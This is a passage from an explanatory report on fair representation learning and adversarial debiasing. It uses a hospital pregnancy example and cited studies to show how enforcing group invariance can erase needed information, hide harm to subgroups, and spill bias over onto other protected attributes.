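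A more favorable theorem in the same paper shows that making the representation independent of the group tends to bring the groups' error rates closer together, provided that the best decision for a given representation is nearly the same in both groups. Pregnancy breaks this condition, because where 25 pregnant women and 25 men share a representation, the best decision is to warn all of the women and none of the men.

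### How strong must the adversary be?

The 50% cap applies when the representation hides gender completely. Training may not go that far, depending on λ, the weight on the adversary's errors. For the hospital, we can work out the λ at which the erasure begins if we assume an ideal adversary, signs that identify pregnancy perfectly, and cross-entropy for both losses.

A representation that records only pregnancy lets the adversary identify 25 of the 500 women, which lowers its loss slightly, from 0.693 to 0.675. The model could raise the adversary's loss by giving some men the same value as the pregnant women. But this raises the model's own loss by at least as much, because any added uncertainty about patients' sex comes from uncertainty about who is pregnant. Mixing in men therefore improves the model's overall objective only when λ is above 1, and the best representation then includes more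 men as λ grows.

| Weight on the adversary (λ) | Men who share the pregnant women's value | Chance of pregnancy the value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 9 | 74% |
| 5 | 18 | 58% |
| Very large | 25 | 50% |

The threshold of 1 assumes that pregnancy is what the model predicts. If pregnancy mattered only a little to the task, a smaller weight could erase it, and if it didn't matter at all, any weight would. A representation that a hospital trains for one purpose and reuses for another can therefore lose information about pregnancy at a lower weight than the table suggests.

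### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

So far the adversary has compared all women with all men. This leads to what Parikh and colleagues call marginal invariance, which means that the representation has the same distribution in every protected group. They contrast it with class-conditional invariance, which requires the same distribution across groups among people with the same true outcome. Marginal invariance implies demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds.

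The second kind is harmless for the pregnancy warning. It requires men and women to look alike among the 975 patients who are not pregnant. The pregnant patients are all women, so there are no pregnant men for them to resemble. A representation that records only pregnancy meets the requirement, and a model built on it can warn all 25 pregnant women and nobody else.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train for this property with two adversaries, one for each true outcome. Each adversary learns to predict the group among people who share that outcome. Zhao and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the groups' errors then drops to zero, and that the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the representation is no larger than the difference in base rates, which is five points for the hospital.

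A developer might want both kinds of invariance, but Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a representation with both contains no information about the outcome when base rates differ. In the hospital example, if women as a whole look like men in the representation, and women who are not pregnant also look like men, then pregnant women must look like everyone else. The highest chance of pregnancy that any value of the representation can indicate then falls from 50% to 2.5%.

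They also calculate how much a model can keep if it gives up a little fairness. For a yes-or-no decision, they measure the predictive signal in a group as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The signal can't exceed

(gap in positive predictions + larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) / difference in base rates

When the base rates are close, the hospital's model needs only a small gap in warning rates between women and men to warn pregnant women. By the same arithmetic, if no patient gets a needless warning, a one-point gap lets it warn one pregnant woman in five, and a five-point gap lets it warn all of them. These figures are upper limits. When Smola and Smola trained three kinds of encoder, one of them adversarial, on two sets of income data and one of criminal records, most of the results fell well below the limit.

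Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance, unlike marginal invariance, survives a change in base rates, as long as people with a given outcome in a given group look the same as before. Suppose the hospital's model, which gives the same value to 25 pregnant women and 25 men, moves to a clinic where 50 of the 500 women are pregnant. That value now belongs to 50 women and 25 men, so it reveals gender again and marginal invariance no longer holds.

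### What happened on real data

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five sets of records and two chest X-ray tasks. The groups were men and women, except in the two crime datasets, where they were defined by race. To widen the gap in base rates, the researchers removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. In the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, this left base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men.

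They first tried an adversarial method, gradient reversal, on the X-rays, with and without conditioning on the diagnosis. Newly trained classifiers could still recover the patient's sex with a score of about 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing, so the main method became fair normalizing flows, which model each group's distribution explicitly and reshape the groups' representations to match. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of near-complete invariance, which many adversaries don't achieve.

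Each cell of the table gives the results for the ordinary model, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. The last column shows the score for the predictions themselves, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Task | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (US census) | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
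| High-level occupation (Dutch census) | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
| High violent crime rate (communities) | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 |
| Credit default (Taiwan) | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray) | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
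| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data. Marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. The altered base rates do not fully explain this increase, since the equalized odds gap under marginal invariance was still 0.27 on the data in their natural proportions. The gap between women and men in the share of positive predictions that were correct also grew, from 0.27 to 0.63. In the hospital this gap would be as large as possible, because all of the warned women are pregnant and none of the warned men are.

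Marginal invariance raised the equalized odds gap on four of the seven tasks and lowered it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The theory allows both results, since it rules out a gap of zero under exact marginal invariance but doesn't require the gap to grow. In the X-ray models, a medium strength of alignment reduced the gap to 0.02 for fluid in the lungs and 0.01 for an enlarged heart, but at the strongest setting it was back up to 0.05 for both. This suggests that some alignment corrected a real disparity in errors, while stronger alignment overcorrected it.

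The results also depend on the cut-off at which a probability becomes a positive prediction. The table uses cut-offs that maximize the difference between the true and false positive rates. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, marginal invariance raised the equalized odds gap only on the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22. It lowered the gap on the other four datasets, including from 0.39 to 0.06 on the US census data. Parikh and colleagues explain that on three of the datasets, including the census data, the aligned model made few positive predictions at that cut-off. A model that identifies hardly anyone has small gaps because its true and false positive rates are close to zero in every group, just as the hospital's model satisfies parity if it warns nobody.

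Class-conditional invariance mostly did better, lowering the equalized odds gap on six of the seven tasks without reducing the prediction score by more than 0.03 on any task. The exception was the crime data, which had only 400 communities in the test set, so chance could explain much of that result. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on groups with equal base rates and then evaluated them as the rates moved apart. The equalized odds gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.05 under class-conditional invariance, while the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 under marginal invariance.

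Parikh and colleagues caution that even after marginal alignment, new classifiers could still recover the group, with scores of 0.52 to 0.58 on the five sets of records and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. This incomplete removal and smaller differences in base rates may partly explain why the conflict was weaker on the X-rays. The experiments compare each group as a whole, so they test the general bound but do not show what happened to smaller groups of women.

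### What class-conditional invariance can erase

Class-conditional invariance protected the pregnant women because pregnancy was the outcome. Suppose instead that the hospital's model predicts who needs a lower dose of some other drug, and that 100 men and 100 women need one, including all 25 pregnant women. These men and women must look alike in the representation. The model can still identify all 200 without error, but any value that marks pregnancy must be as common among the men as among the women, so the 50% cap applies again. A doctor who relied on the representation could learn that a patient needs a lower dose, but not that pregnancy is the reason.

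The same can happen to disease severity. Parikh and colleagues explain that if one sex tends to be sicker among those with a diagnosis, class-conditional invariance forces the model to give patients of different severity the same representation. Imagine 100 women and 100 men with a disease that is severe in 60 of the women and 30 of the men. An encoder that keeps the order of severity within each sex will place the 30 sickest women with the 30 severely ill men, and the other 30 severely ill women with men whose disease is mild. If the hospital then urgently treats the 30% of patients ranked sickest, it treats every severely ill man but only half of the severely ill women. Parikh and colleagues raise this as a concern, but their experiments do not measure it.

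The choice of outcome also matters because people reuse representations. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested representations on tasks other than the one used to train them. On health data, when the new task was only weakly related to the original, representations trained for fairness could produce larger demographic parity gaps than those with no fairness training. Exact marginal invariance would have prevented this, so the methods had evidently hidden the group only as far as the original task required.

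### When is hiding gender worthwhile?

Pregnancy is an extreme case, because it reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly and also determines what the model should do. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, work out when removal does no harm. They call removal effective if it takes out information about the group that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if the representation keeps everything relevant to the outcome when the model is in use. They then prove that it can't be both if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data:

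1. An ideally trained ordinary model encodes information about the group only if that information helps to predict the outcome in the training data.
2. Removal is therefore effective only if the information is useful in training.
3. Removal is harmless only if the information is useless when the model is in use.
4. If the two sets of data have the same distribution, the information can't be useful in one and useless in the other.

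The proof assumes unlimited data and ideal training, but its result agrees with earlier experiments. Jones and colleagues cite four benchmark studies in which such methods did not consistently outperform ordinary training when test data resembled training data.

Hiding sex from a model might help when the training records are biased. If doctors at one hospital often missed a disease in women, the records would wrongly list many sick women as healthy, and a model trained on them would learn to use a patient's sex to predict the doctors' mistakes. Hiding sex could then make the model better at identifying who is actually sick. Jones and colleagues offer this benefit as a hypothesis, and they leave it to experts in each field to judge which differences between groups are real. The danger of a drug in pregnancy is a real difference, present both in training and when the model is in use.

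Zheng and colleagues tested something close to this hypothesis in their study of lung scans, which used an adversary to make age and sex harder to predict from a pretrained model's representations. They reversed the cancer labels for some or all patients of one sex, then trained classifiers on the corrupted labels. With the original representations, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates approached 1, the largest possible, as they reversed more of the men's labels. With the debiased representations, the gap never exceeded 0.046, because a classifier that can't tell the sexes apart can't learn a false rule that applies to only one of them. But the gap alone doesn't show how many cancers the classifier still found.

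The same study is evidence that removing a protected attribute can do little harm to predictions when labels are correct. After removal, the average error in predicting a patient's age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years, while accuracy in predicting lung cancer stayed at 98.6% for the following year and 97.7% for two years. Accuracy is a weak test for a rare disease, since a classifier can score 97.5% by warning nobody. The better evidence is that the classifiers became slightly better at ranking patients by risk, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. But the signs of lung cancer need not reveal a patient's sex, so hiding sex need not hide them. The patients were also between 55 and 74, so the study can't show what would happen to information about pregnancy.

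*Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* reports a larger benefit. The study tested three pretrained models on chest scans of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs. The models missed 63% to 80% of cases among patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% among those aged 75 to 90. For one model, adversarial debiasing for age cut the gap from 33.3 points to 6.9 while lowering the prediction score by only 0.011. The method gave no reliable improvement on another, weaker model. The gap can narrow because a model misses fewer young patients or because it misses more old ones, and only the first would be a clear gain.

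Parikh and colleagues object to full invariance, but they also find that ordinary models encode more about the group than they need. New classifiers could recover sex from their ordinary X-ray models with a score of 0.98. Class-conditional alignment reduced that to about 0.6 and lowered the diagnostic score by only 0.01. They recommend keeping only as much group information as accurate and fair predictions require, rather than trying to remove all of it. The hospital's warning requires a single yes-or-no fact about each patient, from which an adversary could identify one woman in twenty as female.

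## How can a model pass the adversary's test and still be unfair to a subgroup?

A strong adversary can make a model hide information about pregnancy. But a model can also treat pregnant women, or any other subgroup, badly while the adversary's accuracy stays at or near chance. This can happen because good treatment of one subgroup cancels out bad treatment of another, because a subgroup is too small to change an average, or because the model closes the gap between men and women by helping some women and harming others.

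### Cancellation between subgroups

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it satisfies demographic parity for both attributes even though it rejects everyone in two of the four subgroups.

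Suppose there are 1,000 people, 250 in each subgroup. The model accepts all 250 Black men and all 250 white women, and rejects everyone else. A race adversary that sees only the decision can't do better than chance, because half of the accepted people are Black and so are half of the rejected. The same is true of a gender adversary. An adversary that predicts the combination of race and gender can guess "Black man" for everyone accepted and "Black woman" for everyone rejected, and it will be right for 250 of the 500 people in each set. The table gives the best possible results for each adversary, with cross-entropy as the loss.

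| What the adversary predicts | Accuracy without the decision | Accuracy with it | Loss without the decision | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Gender | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Race and gender together | 25% | 50% | 1.386 | 0.693 |

A race adversary that also received each person's gender would always be right, since every accepted man is Black and every accepted woman is white. Write I for the amount by which seeing the decision lowers the best adversary's loss. Then

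I(race and gender) = I(gender) + I(race, for an adversary that knows gender)

which here is 0.693 = 0 + 0.693. The decision carries no information about gender alone or race alone, but a lot about how they go together.

Giving the two separate adversaries the true outcome doesn't help. If half of each subgroup is qualified, the classifier accepts half of the qualified people of each gender and each race, so it also satisfies equalized odds for each attribute.

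Milder cancellation is harder to detect, even for an adversary that predicts race and sex together. If the classifier accepts 55% of Black men and white women and 45% of Black women and white men, the combined adversary's accuracy rises only from 25% to 27.5%, while the separate adversaries for race and sex stay at 50%. Comparing the four acceptance rates directly shows the ten-point gap, provided the data include both attributes for each person.

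Kearns and colleagues found that ordinary learning methods produce similar violations on real data. There is also evidence of partial cancellation after adversarial training. In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) tested an adversarial method that removed age and gender from representations of tweets. They then trained new classifiers to recover each attribute and measured how far these scored above a classifier that always predicts the largest group.

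| Model | Age | Gender | Age and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 14.9 points | 16.5 points | 20.7 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 2.2 points | 1.6 points | 9.1 points |

The last figure is surprisingly high, by a rough calculation. If the groups were equal in size and the two attributes leaked independently, the scores for age and gender would predict a combined score of about 18 points without debiasing and about 2 points with it. The first prediction is close to the result, but the second is far too low. Most of the information that still leaked after debiasing therefore seems to be about the combination of age and gender. These are F1 scores, which differ somewhat from accuracy, and they measure leakage from the representation, not whether the model's decisions favored, say, older women over younger ones.

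Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's method, which uses no adversary, left at most 0.7 points for the combination of age and gender, even when it handled the two separately. They conclude that thoroughly removing each attribute helps protect the combinations. It evidently helped here, but the classifier that accepts Black men and white women shows that it can't guarantee protection.

A more powerful race adversary would not fix cancellation, because no race adversary can do better than 50%. The adversary has to predict race and gender together, or predict race with gender as an input. Either approach covers only the subgroups that the developers have named. A hiring model that rejects pregnant women and accepts more of the other women to compensate produces the same cancellation within one sex, and an adversary that predicts race and gender together would miss it.

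The combined adversary also increases the risk of erasure, because it lowers the cap for some traits. In this population, the cap for a trait found only among Black women falls from 50% to 25%.

### Subgroups too small to matter to the average

Consider again the hospital with 500 men and 500 women, 25 of them pregnant, and suppose that the model's output singles out exactly the pregnant women. The best gender adversary guesses "woman" for those 25 and is right every time. The other 975 patients are 500 men and 475 women, so it guesses "man" for all of them and is right about 500. Its accuracy is

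(25 + 500) / 1,000 = 52.5%

Without the model's output, the adversary's best accuracy would have been 50%. In general, if the sexes are equal in number and the output singles out a share *s* of the women, the best accuracy is 50% + *s*/2. This accuracy depends on the subgroup's size, not on how the model treats it, so it is the same whether the model sends the 25 women to a specialist or denies them treatment.

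The adversary's accuracy may not change when a model singles out a subgroup. In a hospital with 1,000 women and 500 men, an adversary with no information about individual patients predicts "woman" for everyone and is right two thirds of the time. If the model singles out 50 pregnant women, the adversary's best prediction is still "woman" for everyone, because women outnumber men 950 to 500 among the remaining patients. The adversary's cross-entropy loss falls because it can now predict "woman" with certainty for those 50, but a developer who checks only accuracy won't see this change.

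A developer who sees 52.5% accuracy may dismiss it as noise, because an adversary that guessed at random on 1,000 patients would score at least that well about 6% of the time. The evidence is much stronger among the 25 patients who share the same unusual output, all of whom are women. If the model's output had nothing to do with sex, the probability of this would be about one in 33 million. The overall accuracy hides this pattern because it includes the other 975 patients. A better test would measure how often the adversary is right when it is most confident, or compare error rates for pregnant women directly if the data record pregnancy.

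### What weak adversaries miss

The 52.5% figure assumes the best possible adversary, and a real one may fail to identify the pregnant women. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much an adversary can miss. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of the emoji or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They used an adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the representation. The race labels were estimated from dialect and location. Every attribute was split evenly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

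During training, the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50%, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the representation and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict the same attribute. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no debiasing | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
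| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

So the adversary had removed some of the information, but most of the information about gender and age remained. The attacker did slightly better on new tweets, recovering race in the sentiment task with 59.7% accuracy. One likely reason the attacker outperformed the adversary is that it trains on a fixed representation, while the adversary trains on one that is constantly updated to make its predictions worse.

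Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries together. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its task. No setting worked best everywhere, and none removed all the information. When they skewed the data so that each racial group wrote most of the tweets of one sentiment, every larger adversary they tried left more information about race than the original one did. The attacker's accuracy was 64% to 69% with the larger adversaries, compared with 61% with the original.

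An attacker's accuracy of 56% could mean that the representation reveals a little about everyone or a lot about a few people. By the formula above, an attacker could reach 56% by identifying 12% of one group with certainty. Elazar and Goldberg found signs that the information was concentrated in this way. They repeated the race experiment ten times, and at least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of roughly 10,000 tweets. The attackers were right about 776 of those 946, or 82%.

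Rare words may be partly to blame. If a word is used by only a few people, nearly all from one group, it may appear too seldom in training for the network to learn to disguise it. The tweets that attackers consistently recognized did contain rarer words than the tweets they disagreed on. Rare words can't be the whole explanation, because most of the leak came from a later stage of the network. Still, the signs of a small subgroup are rare almost by definition, so adversarial training may be least reliable for the subgroups that need it most.

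Later work found the same pattern with better methods and attackers. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi reported that after their method removed race from tweets, new classifiers scored no more than 0.3 points above the baseline. Akbari and colleagues retested that method and others, including an adversarial one, on fine-tuned language models, and took the best result from several kinds of attacker. Even with the best of the earlier methods, attackers could predict race from the tweets at 12 to 13 points above chance, and gender from a set of online biographies at 14 points above chance. Differences in training may explain some of the gap between the two studies, but the choice of attacker clearly matters. The 2018 survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* had warned that users with more powerful models might recover what the original debiasing seemed to remove.

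The new attackers' accuracy is still an average. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes one of the strongest recent results, again on the biographies. Attackers identified gender with about 56% accuracy, while a classifier still identified the person's profession with about 74%. The paper treats 56% as roughly chance. The larger gender group makes up 53.9% of this dataset, according to Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, so an attacker could score 56% by identifying about one person in 22 in the smaller group with certainty and guessing the larger group for everyone else. That is close to the share of women in the hospital who are pregnant. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average can't rule it out. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also cautions that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that too little of it can give false reassurance.

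Leaked information about the protected attribute matters even when the current decisions look fair. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that some models make fair decisions only because their final stage is too weak to use that information. If another developer trained a stronger classifier on the same representation, the unfairness could return.

A stronger adversary would detect the 25 pregnant women, but whether that helps them depends on how the model uses their pregnancy. If a hiring model rejects applicants because they are pregnant, a strong gender adversary penalizes it. The model might then stop rejecting them, but it could also reject 25 men or hire more of the other women to balance the numbers. If the model uses pregnancy to warn women about a drug, as in the hospital example, the same penalty removes the warning.

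### Costs and benefits that move within a group

The third route leads to unfairness even when an ideal adversary can predict gender no better than chance. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies models that use the protected attribute during training but not afterwards. Adversarial debiasing produces such a model whenever the finished model does not take gender as an input. To raise the share of women it accepts, this kind of model has to favor features that are more common among women. Women who lack those features gain nothing and may lose, while men who have them benefit.

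Lipton and colleagues' first example uses 2,000 artificial job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and an applicant with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, so employers had hired far more men. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. The researchers trained a model with a fairness method that limits the correlation between gender and the model's score. The model made the hiring rates almost equal, with women's rate at 105% of men's, by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom employers would have hired before, and accepted several long-haired men who would have had too little experience to be hired.

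Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that women's hair is on average 10 cm longer than men's. To make up for a six-year difference in experience, the model must count each centimeter as 0.6 years. If it measures hair from the midpoint between the two averages, and keeps the cut-off at 10.2 years, the requirements become:

| Applicant's hair | Credit for hair | Experience needed |
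|---|---|---|
| As long as the average woman's | +3 years | 7.2 years |
| Halfway between the averages | 0 | 10.2 years |
| As short as the average man's | −3 years | 13.2 years |

The average woman now scores 5 + 3 = 8 and the average man 11 − 3 = 8, so the measure for women as a group has improved. But the same change raised the experience a short-haired woman needs from 10.2 years to 13.2, so one with 12 years no longer qualifies.

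Lipton and colleagues found a smaller version of this effect in about 9,000 real applications to a computer science master's program at a large American university, collected over 11 years. They used half for testing. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's results to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. The fairness method rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model admitted. Five of them were women, whom the method was meant to help, and all five had features more typical of the male applicants. Five is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial.

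Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe how this could affect admissions. A model that can't see gender may use an applicant's intended field instead. Because human-computer interaction has attracted more women than machine learning, the model would favor applicants to human-computer interaction and penalize applicants to machine learning, including the women. Fazelpour and Lipton add that this would give women a reason to avoid the fields where they are scarce. They are interpreting the earlier experiment, which described the five rejected women by their features as a whole and not by field.

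### The case for using gender openly

Lipton and colleagues argue that a model which uses gender can reach the same balance between men and women with fewer mistakes. Suppose a university has decided how many women and how many men to admit. The most accurate choice is to admit the candidates most likely to be qualified within each sex, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each. A model that doesn't use gender and admits the same numbers but different people must have admitted a weaker candidate over a stronger one of the same sex. For example, admitting a woman with a 60% chance of being qualified instead of one with a 90% chance lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.6.

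Separate cut-offs also keep the order of candidates within each sex, and if the university never raises the women's cut-off, no woman loses her place. A blind model guarantees neither result. If the other features completely reveal gender, a powerful enough blind model can avoid both problems, but only by reconstructing gender and using it.

In the admissions data, an ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The blind fairness method raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% if accuracy could fall by up to one percentage point. Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets, where separate cut-offs had to match the blind method's accuracy. The table gives the rate of positive predictions for the protected group as a percentage of the rate for everyone else, so 100% is parity.

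| Prediction | Protected group | Ordinary model | Blind fairness method | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Women | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to bank marketing | Married people | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit default | Women | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves | Married people | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | Married people | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

The results support the argument about accuracy, with some reservations. The blind method was an approximation that made the ratio worse on two of the datasets. On the credit data its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%, which made it easy for separate cut-offs to do better. A better blind method might narrow the difference, although by the theorem it can't outperform ideal separate cut-offs at the same acceptance rates. In practice, separate cut-offs need accurate probabilities for each group, which small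 or unrepresentative datasets may not provide. The table also compares only whole groups, so the evidence that women with less typical features lose out comes from the hiring and admissions examples.

### Detecting shifts within a group

A developer can test for this problem without naming a subgroup in advance. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. They trained a second model to predict from the text whether the biography used "she" or "he", and used its output to measure how closely the writing followed feminine norms. Among women who had a given occupation, they then checked whether the occupation model gave higher scores to those with less feminine biographies. Because the test compares women only with other women, it can detect this bias even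 when the model's results are equal for women and men.

In male-dominated occupations, models treated with fairness methods still tended to favor women whose biographies followed masculine norms. Some methods that act during training reduced this bias, but methods that adjust decisions afterwards while keeping the ranking within each gender did not.

This finding limits the case for separate cut-offs, because keeping the order of candidates is an advantage only if that order is already fair. In the hiring example, the order was fair because it depended on experience alone, and a reward for feminine features made it unfair. In the biographies, the order already penalized women for feminine writing, so a reward for such features could partly correct the penalty. The test can distinguish the two cases by comparing equally qualified women. If the model favors those with typically feminine features,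 it has overcorrected, and if it favors those with masculine features, it has corrected too little.

Strengthening a gender adversary makes the problem worse when the original order was fair. In the hair example, a model that closes half of the gap in average scores counts each centimeter of hair as 0.3 years of experience, and a woman with hair as short as the average man's needs 11.7 years. Closing the whole gap raises that to 13.2. The model could also pass the adversary's test by ignoring experience, but that would erase the credit experienced women had earned. An adversary that also received the true outcome would apply less pressure in the hair example, since experience explains most of the difference in past hiring. But in the admissions data it would leave much of the planted discrimination in place, because it would treat the altered decisions as the true outcomes.

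## How often does debiasing for one attribute harm other groups?

Reducing a model's bias on one protected attribute can increase or decrease its bias on another, an effect researchers call bias spillover. For example, debiasing a model for gender can change how it treats people of different races or ages. Spillover is easier to measure than harm to a hidden subgroup, because many public datasets record at least two protected attributes for each person.

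A small example shows how spillover can arise. A lender has 400 applicants, 100 from each of four subgroups, and approves 180 of them. It then closes the gap between men and women by changing only the borderline decisions, approving 15 more white women and rejecting 15 more non-white men.

| Subgroup (100 people each) | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60 | 60 |
| White women | 45 | 60 |
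| Non-white men | 45 | 30 |
| Non-white women | 30 | 30 |

Before the change, men led women by 15 percentage points, and white applicants led non-white applicants by the same amount. Afterwards, the gender gap was zero and the racial gap was 30 points. An adversary that saw only the decisions could no longer predict gender better than chance.

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* why reject option classification, a popular method, often widens the gap on a second attribute. The method changes uncertain decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group. White women and non-white men tend to be the uncertain cases, because each belongs to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group.

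### Eleven methods on five datasets

Chen and colleagues compared 11 debiasing methods on five datasets: US census records, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, credit card defaults, and two years of a survey of medical care. Each dataset has two protected attributes, either sex and race or sex and age. They debiased for one attribute and measured the change in fairness on the other, then swapped the two. They used four kinds of model and three measures of fairness: the gap in positive predictions, the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They tested each method in the resulting 120 scenarios and repeated each scenario 20 times with a new random split of the data.

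They then applied each method to both attributes together and measured intersectional fairness as the largest gap between any two of the four subgroups. For example, if the subgroups' approval rates are 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the gap is 30 percentage points. This part of the study had 60 scenarios for each method.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which each result occurred.

| Method | Gap on the other attribute grew | Grew with a large effect | Intersectional gap shrank | Shrank with a large effect |
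|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (gives training records different weights) | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% | 68.3% |
| Disparate impact remover (adjusts the input features) | 54.2% | 1.7% | 68.3% | 43.3% |
| Meta fair classifier (optimizes fairness in training) | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% | 16.7% |
| **Adversarial debiasing** | **64.2%** | **40.0%** | **36.7%** | **31.7%** |
| Prejudice remover (adds a penalty in training) | 70.8% | 45.0% | 75.0% | 53.3% |
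| Equalized odds processing (changes finished predictions) | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% | 51.7% |
| Calibrated equalized odds (changes finished predictions) | 37.5% | 4.2% | 61.7% | 43.3% |
| Reject option classification (changes uncertain predictions) | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Fair-SMOTE (adds synthetic records) | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 38.3% |
| MAAT (combines models trained for accuracy and for fairness) | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% | 71.7% |
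| FairMask (replaces the protected attributes with estimates) | 50.0% | 18.3% | 93.3% | 68.3% |

Adversarial debiasing widened the gap on the other attribute in 77 of its 120 scenarios (64%), slightly above the average of 57.5% for all 11 methods. This is weaker evidence than it appears because Chen and colleagues counted any increase in the average gap, however small. A method with no systematic effect would therefore widen the gap in about half of scenarios, as reweighting did.

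The column for large effects is more informative. An increase counts as large if it is statistically significant and if a randomly chosen run with the method has a wider gap than a randomly chosen run without it at least 71% of the time, ignoring ties. Adversarial debiasing produced a large increase in 48 of the 120 scenarios (40%), while five of the other methods did so in fewer than 5%. But the test measures how consistently the gap grows, so a gap that grows by only half a point in nearly every run would still count as a large effect.

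We also can't tell from a wider gap who became worse off. In the lending example, the racial gap grew partly because non-white men lost approvals and partly because white women gained them. If the lender had approved the extra women without rejecting any men, the racial gap would still have grown, though nobody would have been worse off.

When Chen and colleagues targeted both attributes, adversarial debiasing reduced the intersectional gap in only 22 of 60 scenarios. On average, it narrowed the gap in positive predictions by 0.4 points but widened the gap in true positive rates by 4.6 points and in the combined measure of true and false positives by 3.2 points. The last two are increases of 57.5% and 48.6% by the paper's calculation, but these percentages look larger because the original gaps were small. We might expect this pattern from an adversary that sees only the predictions, since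 it enforces demographic parity and not equalized odds.

The models' average accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen no sign of a problem.

Four methods did much better. MAAT, FairMask and reweighting reduced the intersectional gap in at least 90% of scenarios, and equalized odds processing did so in 85%. Equalized odds processing was also the least likely to widen the gap on an attribute it did not target, and it does not need access to the training data. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with a crude baseline that replaces more and more of a model's predictions with the most common outcome, which shrinks every gap by making the model less useful for everyone. MAAT, FairMask and reweighting balanced fairness and performance better than this baseline in 77% to 81% of cases, compared with an average of 52% for all the methods.

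Debiasing for one attribute often harms other groups, but not always, and the outcome depends heavily on the method. The results for adversarial debiasing come from one implementation of a method that is hard to tune, so a more careful setup might do better.

### Does correlation between attributes explain spillover?

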